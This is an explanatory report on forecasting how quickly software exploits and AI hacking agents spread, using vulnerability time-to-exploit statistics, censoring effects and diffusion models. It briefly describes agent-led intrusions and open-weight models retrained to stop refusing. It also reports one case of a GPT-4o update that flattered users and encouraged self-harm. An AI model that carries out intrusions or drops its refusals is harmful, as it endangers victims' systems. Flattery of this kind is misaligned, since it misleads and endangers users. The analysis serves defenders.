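# Forecasting how fast autonomous hacking capabilities spread after they are first demonstrated

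## What is being forecast when people ask how fast an attack capability will spread?

A forecast of how fast an attack capability spreads estimates the time from when somebody shows that a way of breaking into computers works to when many attackers use it. The capability may be knowledge of a single mistake in a program, a finished tool, or an AI system that can carry out much of a break-in by itself. Defenders want the estimate so they know roughly how long they have to repair, replace or disconnect whatever is at risk. Most of the evidence, and therefore the vocabulary, comes from mistakes in ordinary software, which security organisations have dated and catalogued for decades.

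### The life of a flaw

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the software's owner did not allow. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) proposed a life cycle for flaws that later work still builds on: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. An imaginary flaw in a file-transfer program that thousands of companies run illustrates most of these stages.

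A programmer makes the mistake in 2023 and nobody notices. On 10 January 2025 a researcher finds it and privately tells the vendor, the company that makes the program. On 1 March the vendor tells the public about the flaw (disclosure) and releases a patch, a corrected version that each customer has to install. The flaw gets a CVE number, its identifier in a worldwide public list. On 9 March another researcher posts a working exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. Public exploit code is not itself an attack, and defenders use it to test their repairs.

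On 15 March an intruder copies files from a company that has not yet installed the patch. This is exploitation in the wild, meaning use of the flaw against a system without its owner's consent. A week later the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws with evidence of real attacks. By 20 April three unrelated groups are using the exploit. By 1 June attack kits include it ready-made, and dozens of groups use it, most of which could not have written it themselves.

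The attack of 15 March counts as n-day exploitation because it came after disclosure. If an investigator reading old server logs in July finds that a spy agency had used the flaw on 20 February, the case becomes zero-day exploitation, meaning that the attacks began before disclosure. The time to exploit, counted from disclosure to the first known attack, drops from 14 days to minus 9, although only the evidence has changed. The labels also vary between authors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated software repair, calls a flaw a zero-day until a patch exists, even if the flaw is already public. If a vendor discloses a flaw in March and patches it in April, an attack in between is a zero-day under that definition but an n-day under the one based on disclosure.

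Real flaws need not follow the order in the example. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of flaws, treats the publication of an exploit and the observation of attacks as separate events, which the older model had combined under "scripting". CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* assumes no causal link between them, since attackers can keep an exploit to themselves, in which case others learn that it exists only from the attacks.

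Confusing the publication of exploit code with actual exploitation can badly distort a measurement. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced each date in a large public database of flaws back to its source. They found that one data feed had recorded published exploit code as exploitation, and that these entries made up 40% of the exploitation dates in their first count. After they relabelled the entries, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

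Catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities use their own definitions of exploitation. Under the rules in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, exploitation includes failed attempts and attacks on honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract intruders), but not scanning for vulnerable machines or exploit code that nobody has used in an attack. A flaw can therefore enter the catalog before any attack using it has caused harm.

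### Four stages, and where to start counting

Flaws, tools and AI capabilities have different histories, but the same four stages describe how each spreads. First demonstration is the first credible public showing that the capability works, in a laboratory or in an attack. First hostile use is the first confirmed use by an attacker against a real victim. Repeated use begins when several unrelated attackers have adopted the capability. Widespread use begins when many have, and forecasters have to define "many" as a number in each forecast.

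For the imaginary flaw, the demonstration was the exploit code of 9 March. For a tool, it might be a conference talk or a leak. For an AI system, it might be a published test on a cyber range, a simulated network where researchers check whether a model can complete a whole attack. Stages can also coincide, as demonstration and hostile use do when the world first learns of a technique from a break-in.

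"How fast did it spread?" then has as many answers as there are pairs of dates. For the imaginary flaw, leaving out the spy agency, the answers in days are these:

| Counting from | To first hostile use (15 March) | To repeated use (20 April) | To widespread use (1 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private discovery (10 January) | 64 | 100 | 142 |
| Disclosure and patch (1 March) | 14 | 50 | 92 |
| Public exploit code (9 March) | 6 | 42 | 84 |
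| First hostile use (15 March) | – | 36 | 78 |

Somebody who says the flaw spread in six days and somebody who says it took nearly five months can both be right.

A real case from the 1990s followed the same pattern more slowly. On 5 February 1996 a researcher disclosed a flaw in phf, a small directory program that came with popular web servers, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. Arbaugh and colleagues found a little hostile activity in the spring, the first known attack script in June, and no marked rise in break-ins until August. Break-ins continued until November 1998. From this and two similar histories, they concluded that automating an exploit does more to set off widespread break-ins than disclosing the flaw does. Three cases are weak evidence, particularly because they chose the flaws with the most reported incidents, which excluded flaws whose exploitation never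 spread. It is still useful to distinguish flaws that skilled people can exploit from flaws that anyone can, and the same distinction arises with AI.

Private discovery is the most natural starting date but the least usable, because the finder may never tell anyone. None of the 3,758 exploited flaws that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined had a published date for the report to its vendor. The end date is also uncertain. In their data, 2,401 of the exploitation dates were the day a catalog listed the flaw, so the attacks had usually begun earlier by an unknown amount.

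The starting point is also unclear for AI capabilities. A developer may see an ability in internal tests, announce it later, then release it to selected customers, and only later, or never, to everyone. One example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model much better at developing exploits than its predecessors. When Halstead and Righetti (2026) discussed it in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Anthropic had announced the model but had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. A forecaster who measures from the announcement would already have been counting the time to spread, while one who measures from unrestricted release would not have started.

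A forecast also depends on whether it tracks the best system available at the time or a fixed level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models the spread of a fixed level. The developer with the most computing power reaches a given ability first. As training becomes more efficient, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, but by then the leader has moved on to greater abilities. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between an ability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Questions about spread are nearly always about a fixed level, since attackers who remain a year behind the best model are still a threat if last year's model was good enough for the attack.

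### AI agents and the models behind them

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text and code) connected to tools so that it can plan and carry out many steps by itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also describes agents as adapting as they go and working with little or no human oversight. News reports often confuse agent-led intrusions with attacks in which a person uses AI for help. In an agent-led intrusion, the agent chooses and carries out most of the steps, whereas a criminal who has a chatbot polish a fraudulent email still runs the attack.

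How far such an agent can spread depends a good deal on who holds the model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers use it through a service, so the developer can check who they are, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, which are the numbers that training produced. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Users can also switch off any filters that come with open weights and retrain the model until it stops refusing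 harmful requests.

For forecasting, a developer's inability to see how its open-weight model is used may matter as much as its inability to control that use. The developer of a closed model could notice the first hostile use and report it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open-weight models cannot observe later use or trace misuse to its source. The first hostile use of such a model will therefore probably become known late, through victims and investigators. Tse and colleagues also give two reasons not to assume that a release leads immediately to mass use. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now favours well-resourced attackers, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws and respond to incidents.

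### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report that about 30% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, have resolved yes. For a new question there, 30% is a reasonable starting estimate if nothing else is known about it. The database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used gives a base rate closer to the subject. In November 2026 it held 418,263 CVE records, with evidence of exploitation for 3,690 of them, or just under nine in a thousand. The true share would be higher if some attacks went unnoticed.

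Nine in a thousand is a reasonable starting estimate for a flaw known only by its number, but a poor one for a flaw in a popular product with exploit code already in circulation. A narrower class of similar flaws would work better there, but it contains fewer cases, so its rate is less certain. Choosing a class is harder for AI agents, because each candidate (software flaws, leaked tools, earlier changes in criminal method) resembles them only in some respects. A common remedy is to use several classes, though people disagree about how much weight to give each. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes an instruction for AI forecasters to estimate a probability for each class and then combine them, weighted by how informative each class is about the case in hand. If leaked tools suggested a 60% chance of widespread use within a year, software flaws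 suggested 20%, and the forecaster trusted the comparison with tools three times as much, the combined estimate would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

### Questions that somebody can score

A forecast is useful only if people can tell afterwards whether it was right. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely if the event happened. Verbs that seem clear, such as "spread", often fail this test. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the driverless-taxi company Waymo will "expand" to London, which could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

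Forecasters have already tried questions about AI and hacking. A Metaculus question of January 2025 asked whether a large-scale cyberattack would happen by the end of that year with generative AI as an important cause. The deadline was clear, but the headline doesn't define "large-scale" or "important". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) was much more careful. It specified which countries and types of infrastructure counted and who could attribute the attack, gave examples of sufficient disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours, and closed on 1 July 2026. The final forecast from its 67 forecasters was 4%, and the question resolved as no.

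Even that question could have resolved yes without involving an agent, because credible reporting that called an attack "AI-enabled" was enough to meet the AI condition, and AI-written phishing messages qualified. One outcome also does not show that 4% was the right forecast. Bosse and colleagues explain that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes results from many questions. Careful drafting does not prevent every problem either, and Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions.

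For the subject at hand, a vague question would be: "Will AI hacking agents spread quickly once criminals get hold of them?" It has no threshold and no deadline, and the starting event could pass without anyone seeing it. A version that somebody could score might read:

> Will at least ten unrelated attackers each carry out an agent-led intrusion in 2027 using an open-weight model? An intrusion counts only if a national cybersecurity agency, or a security firm that investigated it, publishes a report by 31 March 2028 finding that an AI agent running on an open-weight model chose and carried out most of the steps, and that the attacker got into a real victim's system without the victim's consent. Attacks on decoys do not count. Attackers count as unrelated unless a published report links them.

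The three extra months allow time for slow investigations. Some cases will still be missed, so a "no" could mean that the intrusions happened but nobody published the evidence.

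## How soon after disclosure is a software flaw first exploited?

Published estimates of when a flaw is first exploited range from a week before the vendor's patch to about ten months after disclosure. Most of that variation comes from differences in the choice of flaws, the starting date and the averaging method. A forecaster who uses a figure without checking these can be wrong by most of a year.

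### Mandiant's series, from 63 days to minus seven

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which periodically calculates the average time to exploit for flaws it knows attackers have exploited. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018, minus one for 2024 and an estimated minus seven for 2025. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*, which quotes Mandiant's analysts at length, gives figures for the middle of the series and reports the 63 days as the average for 2018 and 2019 combined. The 2023 figure appears in CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

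| Period | Mean time to exploit (days) | Flaws in the sample | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 | not given | not given |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 | not given | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 | not given | not given |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | not given | not given |

The averages include zero-days. The last two could not be negative otherwise, and Duo's account shows that Mandiant was already counting zero-days when the average was 32 days. Seven of the 246 flaws from 2021 and 2022 had no patch, so Mandiant's analysts stopped counting days for those seven at the end of the year. They said the average would have been 20 days without that cutoff. A 12-day difference across 246 flaws comes to about 2,950 days, or roughly 420 for each of the seven. Removing the cutoff would lower the average only if time under attack without a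 patch counts as negative.

Mandiant also measures from the patch, although summaries of its work often say "disclosure". A Google community manager posting as matthewnichols (2024) confirms in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* that Mandiant defines a zero-day as a flaw exploited before a patch is available, and that it excludes end-of-life products. An attack between disclosure and patch therefore counts as negative time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) likewise describes the minus seven figure as exploitation that routinely begins before a patch exists.

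Zero-days enter the average as negative numbers and n-days as positive ones, so the average can fall without any attacker getting faster. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, six of them 10 days before the patch and four of them 95 days after it. The mean is (6 × −10 + 4 × 95) ÷ 10 = 32 days. The next year they exploit seven flaws 10 days before the patch and three 95 days after it. The mean drops to 21.5 days only because one more of the ten flaws was exploited before its patch.

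Mandiant's real sample shifted by about that much, from 62% zero-days to 70%, while its average time to exploitation fell from 32 days to 5. The fall is probably due partly to this shift and partly to faster n-day attacks. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the same two reasons.

The n-days alone are a better measure of how quickly attackers react to a disclosure. Subtracting the 153 zero-days from the 2021–22 sample leaves 93 n-days. Attackers first exploited 29 of these (31%) within a month and 23 (25%) only after six months. For 2023, CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, and that only two n-days took longer than six months.

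That is a large change, but the 2023 sample contains just 41 n-days, and Mandiant published its analysis in October 2024, which left less time to observe late exploitation of flaws from 2023. N-day exploitation also had not been speeding up steadily before then. In the previous analysis, Mandiant's analysts thought n-day timelines might have grown slightly.

Negative values also make the average harder to interpret. A zero-day attack that began 60 days before the patch lowers the mean more than one that began five days before, so the mean falls when vendors take longer to release patches or when investigators trace attacks to earlier dates. In September 2025, for example, extortionists emailed customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite, claiming to have stolen documents. Mandiant then found evidence that the break-ins had begun by August, which moved the time to exploit for that flaw further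 below zero.

With better records, investigators might find that many other flaws were also exploited earlier than current dates suggest. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study in which Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. If zero-day attacks still go unnoticed for nearly that long, the estimate of minus seven days puts first exploitation much too late.

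### Means, medians and the dates that catalogs record

A few late cases can also raise an average a lot. If attackers exploit five flaws after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 300 days, the mean is 62 days and the median, the middle value, is 3. If the last flaw takes 130 days instead of 300, the mean drops to 28 and the median stays at 3. Real data are just as lopsided. In another study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, Householder and colleagues measured how long exploit code took to appear for 3,164 flaws, and found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91.

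The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalog. Rapid7 (2026) found that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. The mean in its full report fell from 61 days to 28.5. Since the median fell by only 3.5 days, most of the drop in the mean must have come from the slowest cases. Both figures also depend on how quickly CISA's staff confirm and list attacks. If they did so three days sooner, both figures would fall by three days even if the attacks didn't change.

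Rapid7's report on 2022, as quoted by TechTarget, gave a median of one day from disclosure to exploitation, with 56% of the flaws exploited within a week. Comparing that median with the five days for 2025 doesn't show that attackers slowed down, because the two figures measure different things. The 2022 figure measures the time to known exploitation and covers only the flaws that Rapid7 chose to include in that report, while the 2025 figure measures the time to a catalog entry.

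At the other extreme, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median delay of 298 days between disclosure and the first evidence of exploitation. This figure covers the 2,389 of their 3,758 exploited flaws that had usable evidence of exploitation after disclosure. The middle half of the delays ranged from 28 to 1,317 days. For another 69 flaws, the evidence predated disclosure by a median of 4.3 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy kept the two groups separate to avoid mixing exploitation before and after disclosure, the same problem that makes Mandiant's average hard to interpret.

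The 298-day median is not how long attackers usually wait, because the sample includes flaws of every age and most of its end dates are the dates when catalogs listed the flaws. The least reliable of these dates came from catalogs that entered a backlog all at once. CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, its catalog's first day, and the import of one honeypot operator's history added 324 on a single day in October 2023. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 1,041 exploitation dates that fell on such days and excluded them from the median.

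Even the remaining dates can be later than the actual first exploitation. A honeypot, for instance, can only record attacks from the day it starts running. The true median is therefore probably well below 298 days.

Errors can also make exploitation look earlier than it was. One catalog had set the listing date of 375 entries to the exact second the flaw was published. Accepting those dates would have raised the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157.

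### Why recent flaws look faster

The steepest fall in time to exploitation comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website whose call to action has many signatories in the security industry. ZeroDayClock's *Methodology* explains that the site groups flaws with confirmed exploitation by the year in their CVE number and measures the time from publication of the CVE record to first exploitation. The median is 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the site projects a time to exploitation of one minute in 2028.

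Much of that fall would appear even if attackers had never changed their pace. Suppose they exploit ten flaws from 2018 after 0, 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 600, 900, 1,500 and 2,000 days, and that ten flaws from 2025 will follow the same schedule. Eight years after publication, an analyst can see all ten of the 2018 cases, with a median of 200 days and a mean of 544. One year after publication, the analyst can see only the first six of the 2025 cases, with a median of 20 days and a mean of 73. The slower 2025 cases are missing because they haven't happened yet, an effect called censoring.

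The site's table dates from May 2026. By then, flaws published in 2018 had been public for seven or eight years, but those published in 2025 had been public for at most about sixteen months, too short a time to show a delay of 771 days. The 44 flaws from 2026, which had a mean delay of 2.4 days, had been public for at most a little over four months.

The early years have the opposite problem, because CISA's catalog did not exist before November 2021. If attackers first used a flaw the day after its publication on 1 July 2018, but CISA's listing is the only date on record, the calculated time to exploit is at least 1,221 days. To correct for this, ZeroDayClock uses dates from a collection of exploit code when an older flaw has no catalog date, but those are not dates of attacks. The figures for 2018 are therefore probably too long and those for 2025 too short, so a line drawn through them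 slopes down too steeply.

jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that the site starts from the wrong date. A CVE record can appear well after a flaw becomes public. The record for one flaw in the mail program Sendmail carries a 1999 number, although somebody had disclosed the flaw in 1983. More ordinary delays are enough to create false zero-days. If a researcher publishes a flaw on 1 May, attackers use it on 10 May and the CVE record follows on 20 May, then attackers needed nine days, but a calculation based on the CVE date gives minus ten.

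The blog's author works on VulnDB, a commercial database that tracks disclosure dates separately, and so has an interest in the argument. Still, the two counts differed widely. At the time, the site showed 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB had 89.

The timing of first exploitation probably did change. According to ZeroDayClock, attackers had used 19% of the 273 exploited flaws from 2018 (about 52) by the day of publication. For 2025, the figure was 54% of 483 (about 261). Censoring can't inflate the 2025 count, because those attacks had all begun by publication day. The number of flaws first exploited after publication day barely changed, from about 221 to 222, even though the 2018 flaws had seven more years in which to be attacked. The evidence is therefore consistent with more early exploitation and no decline in later exploitation.

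It is hard to say how much more common early attacks have become, because investigators also got better at recording them. Google's yearly counts of exploited zero-days have not risen steadily. In *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, Stone and Sadowski (2024) counted 97 that year, over 50% more than in 2022 but fewer than the record 106 in 2021.

A median of zero or less also means only that attackers had used at least half of the year's exploited flaws by publication day, however much later they exploited the rest. In the site's data, that share was 48% for 2024, with a median of half a day, and 54% for 2025.

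The share of flaws attacked on or before publication day depends heavily on which flaws are in the sample. VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own catalog of exploited flaws, put it at about 29% in its *State of Exploitation 2026*. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's 69 flaws are under 3% of those with a usable order of events. A catalog that includes many old flaws, or that records attacks late, will give a low share. A sample of recent flaws will give a high one because it doesn't yet include those that will first be attacked long after publication.

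The simplest remedy for censoring is to track every flaw for the same length of time after disclosure. In the ten-flaw example, attackers exploit four of the ten within 90 days in both years, so an analyst who counts only those 90 days correctly finds no change. The analyst leaves flaws that have been public for less than 90 days for the next count. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses windows of this kind.

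### What happens to 1,000 new flaws

Every series so far leaves out the flaws that nobody exploited. This can hide whether the risk is rising or falling, as well as its size, because exploitation can speed up among exploited flaws while the danger from a new flaw falls. Suppose vendors publish 1,000 flaws in one year and attackers exploit 16 of them, eight within a week. The next year vendors publish 2,000, and attackers exploit 12, again eight within a week. The share of exploited flaws hit within a week rises from half to two thirds, but the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw within a week falls from 8 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000.

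Mosk provides figures for all flaws. The data cover 103,229 flaws with CVE numbers, published between January 2024 and March 2026, and follow them to 28 October 2026. Mosk took exploitation dates from the CISA and VulnCheck catalogs and divided the flaws by the firm whose product they affect. The first group consists of 13 large US organisations, among them Microsoft, Apple and Google, that later received early access to an AI model for finding flaws. Converted to rates per 1,000 flaws, the results are these:

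| Per 1,000 published flaws | 13 large US organisations | 26 other large non-Chinese firms | Chinese firms | Everyone else | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited by publication day | 13.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Exploited within 90 days | 18.3 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Exploited by October 2026 | 23.9 | 14.2 | 16.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| With public exploit code by October 2026 | 46.1 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 45.3 |

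Out of 1,000 newly published flaws of all kinds, attackers are already using about seven on the day of publication. They start using about four more in the next 90 days, and another five by October 2026, between seven and 34 months after publication. That makes 16, and neither catalog records any exploitation of the other 984. About 45 of the 1,000 have public exploit code, so at least 29 have public code but no recorded attack.

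The same figures allow a rough estimate of the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that attackers begin to exploit a flaw, given that they have not done so yet. In the first three months after publication, attackers begin exploiting about 1.3 of the 1,000 flaws per month. If vendors published the flaws evenly over the period, Mosk could follow each one for about 17 more months on average, so the five later cases work out to about 0.3 per month. The hazard rate thus drops to about a quarter of its early level, which means that a flaw still unexploited after three months poses less risk to anyone who hasn't patched it, but some risk remains.

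Sixteen in 1,000 is higher than the nine in 1,000 from Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's database, which covers CVE records of every age and relies on different catalogs. The true rate could well be even higher. In a March 2026 comparison on jericho.blog, VulnDB listed 6,810 exploited flaws and VulnCheck listed 4,621. Excluding the more than 800 VulnDB entries that have no CVE number, VulnDB's list is still about 30% longer than VulnCheck's. If it were also 30% longer for recent flaws, the rate would be about 20 in 1,000.

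The Chinese firms show how much the recorded timing depends on how closely investigators watch a product. Attackers eventually exploited their flaws about as often as those of most other vendors, but the first evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 175 days after publication, compared with zero days for the 13 US organisations. The exploited flaws were mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers take over in bulk, and few of them reached CISA's catalog because CISA concentrates on US government networks. Mosk concludes that investigators notice attacks on Chinese products later, not that such attacks are rarer. The 175 days is therefore a poor measure of how quickly attackers act.

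An average over all vendors also hides differences that matter to defenders. A flaw in a product from one of the 13 US organisations was about three times as likely to have been exploited within 90 days as one in a Chinese firm's product. Among flaws that attackers were not already using at publication, close to 5 in 1,000 were exploited over the next 90 days in both groups of large firms outside China. Most of the extra early risk in the big US products came from attacks already under way when the flaw became public, which patching after disclosure could not have prevented.

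### What the record of skilled intruders adds

Low exploitation rates across all flaws offer little reassurance to an organisation that a capable group has targeted. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) used more than 500 reports to build a database of 86 such groups, many of which work for states, and over 350 of their campaigns between 2008 and 2020. Most of the campaigns that exploited flaws used publicly known ones, contrary to the belief that such groups rely on zero-days.

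The study also estimated how different habits of updating five common products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, would have affected companies' odds of compromise. A company that waited a month before installing each update had 4.9 times the odds of one that installed it at once, and a company that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. The odds therefore rose more in the first month of delay than in either of the next two. This fits the falling hazard rate in Mosk's data, although the unit here is the campaign, so a single flaw may count many times. Even a company that updated at once could still be compromised in 14% to 33% of the attacks it faced.

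Di Tizio and colleagues also split the attacks that occur before a flaw is published by whether an update was already available. Vendors sometimes release an update that happens to remove a flaw before anyone has published it. In those cases, a victim could have prevented the attack by updating, even without knowing that the flaw existed.

The study covers only campaigns that somebody detected and wrote about, and groups that reuse old exploits are probably easier to catch than groups with new ones. Its data end in 2020, and it measures how exposed slow updaters are to all later attacks, so it cannot show when a flaw was first exploited. It is better evidence that skilled attackers considered publicly known flaws worth using years before AI could help them.

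### How much of the fall came before capable AI agents

AI systems that can find and exploit flaws largely by themselves arrived late in this history. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected firms in April 2026. Mosk cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. Starting the AI period at the end of 2024 is therefore cautious, since the period then includes several months when agents were still weak.

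Whatever the true size of the acceleration, AI agents can't have caused most of it, because most of it came too early. Mandiant's average fell by 70 days in all, from 63 to minus seven. It had fallen by 58 days by 2023 and by 64, about nine tenths of the total, by 2024. ZeroDayClock's median, which has its faults, had dropped from 771 days to half a day for flaws from 2024. Zero-day exploitation jumped even earlier. Sadowski and Charrier (2023), in *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way*, counted 81 exploited zero-days in 2021 and 55 in 2022, and even the lower figure was almost double that for 2020.

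In 2025, Mandiant's average fell by a further six days, Rapid7's median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the number of new high-severity flaws that Rapid7 could confirm attackers had exploited rose from 71 to 146. AI may have contributed to any of these changes. Rapid7 thinks it sped up existing methods, mainly phishing, reconnaissance and writing malware. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The six-day fall is too small to be strong evidence, since the treatment of seven unpatched flaws changed the 2021–22 average by twelve days.

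## How quickly does an exploit spread from its first user to many attackers?

Sometimes only a few attackers use an exploit for most of a year, until the flaw becomes public and others start using it. Many exploits never spread beyond their first few users. Researchers can rarely count attackers directly, so they count attacked computers, attacked companies or exploits on sale. These counts can all rise without any new attackers.

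### Before and after disclosure

Some of the best evidence on the period before disclosure comes from Symantec, an antivirus company whose customers could opt in to sharing records of the program files they downloaded. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched 32 billion of these records from 11 million computers, dating back to February 2008. They took flaws that had since become public and looked up when the malicious files Symantec had linked to each one first appeared on a customer's computer. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they counted the flaw as a zero-day.

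Of the 18 flaws found, 11 had not previously been identified as zero-days. The time from first use to disclosure averaged 312 days, with a median of about eight months and a range of 19 days to 30 months. Some of the attacks may have begun before the records did, so the true durations could be longer.

In that time, 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and eight of those reached three or fewer. The other three reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million. Bilge and Dumitraş attribute the 450,000 to Conficker and four other worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. A few malware writers can therefore account for attacks on hundreds of thousands of computers.

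After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw. For the upper figure, which is often quoted, Bilge and Dumitraş compared downloads of the malicious files before disclosure with antivirus detections after it, so some of the increase may come from the change of measure.

The number of distinct malicious files exploiting each flaw also rose, by a factor of 183 to 85,000. This is better evidence that new attackers were joining in, but it isn't conclusive, because criminals often repackage the same exploit to get past antivirus software. Bilge and Dumitraş doubt that repackaging alone could explain such large increases, and think other malware authors were building proven exploits into their own programs.

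The 18 flaws are not a complete sample. The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, partly because it couldn't detect attacks through websites or recognise malware whose file changes with every copy. It also couldn't find exploits for flaws that were still secret, so it left out exploits that never spread beyond their first users.

Even so, the results suggest that much of the delay between a zero-day's first hostile use and its widespread use passes before the vulnerability is disclosed. If a defender had noticed one of these attacks after one month instead of ten, the exploit would probably have spread about nine months earlier. A long average delay from first use therefore doesn't show that attackers are slow to copy each other.

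The spread also does not end quickly. When the study ended, 58% of the antivirus signatures for these flaws were still detecting attacks, in some cases more than three years after disclosure.

### The S-shaped curve

Researchers who study how new products and ideas catch on often find that the number of users follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few people know about the product, then quickly as users influence one another, and then levels off as the supply of potential users runs out. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a simple formula for this curve in 1969. Applied to attackers, it is:

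> New users per month = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

Here, N is the number of attackers who have used the exploit so far, and m is the number who ever will. The monthly chance that an attacker takes up the exploit independently, for instance after reading the disclosure, is p. The parameter q measures how much that chance rises as others take it up, because they share code, sell it or show that it is profitable. The first bracket is therefore the monthly hazard rate for attackers who will eventually use the exploit.

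If nobody is using the exploit at the start, the total number of users after t months is:

> N(t) = m × (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p + q)t))

Suppose exploit A works on an obscure mail server and comes with simple instructions. Only 40 attackers will ever use it, but they take it up quickly, with p = 0.05 and q = 1. Exploit B works on a popular firewall but takes some skill to adapt. 400 attackers will eventually use it, but they take it up more slowly, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4.

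For exploit A after three months, e^(−1.05 × 3) is about 0.043, so the number of users is 40 × 0.957 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.043), or about 21. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Months since the start | Users of exploit A | Users of exploit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 |
| 6 | 39 | 83 |
| 12 | 40 | 307 |

Exploit A reaches half of its eventual users in about 2.9 months and exploit B in 9.1 months, so A spreads about three times as fast by that measure. But if a forecaster defines widespread use as 20 attackers, both exploits reach it just before the end of the third month. If the threshold is 50 attackers, B reaches it in under five months and A never does.

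The early counts in this example are also a poor guide to final reach. After three months, the two exploits had 21 and 22 users, but one was already about halfway to its final reach and the other had barely started.

Real exploits fit the formula only roughly. It assumes that m is fixed, but patching reduces the number of worthwhile targets and so the number of interested attackers. It also counts everyone who has ever used the exploit, including those who have stopped. p and q can also jump partway through, for instance when somebody publishes working code.

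### What full disclosure changes

Researchers who find a flaw can tell everyone immediately (full disclosure) or first tell only the vendor or security companies, so that work on a patch can start before the flaw is public (limited disclosure). *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares how attacks spread after each type of disclosure.

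Mitra and Ransbotham analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch network traffic and raise an alert when it matches the pattern of a known exploit. According to Siddharth Bhattacharya's course summary of the paper, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers used a non-linear regression, a Cox model and a Poisson model. The Cox model estimates how a factor changes a hazard rate, here a firm's daily risk of a first attack. A Poisson model is a standard way to analyse counts, such as the number of attacks.

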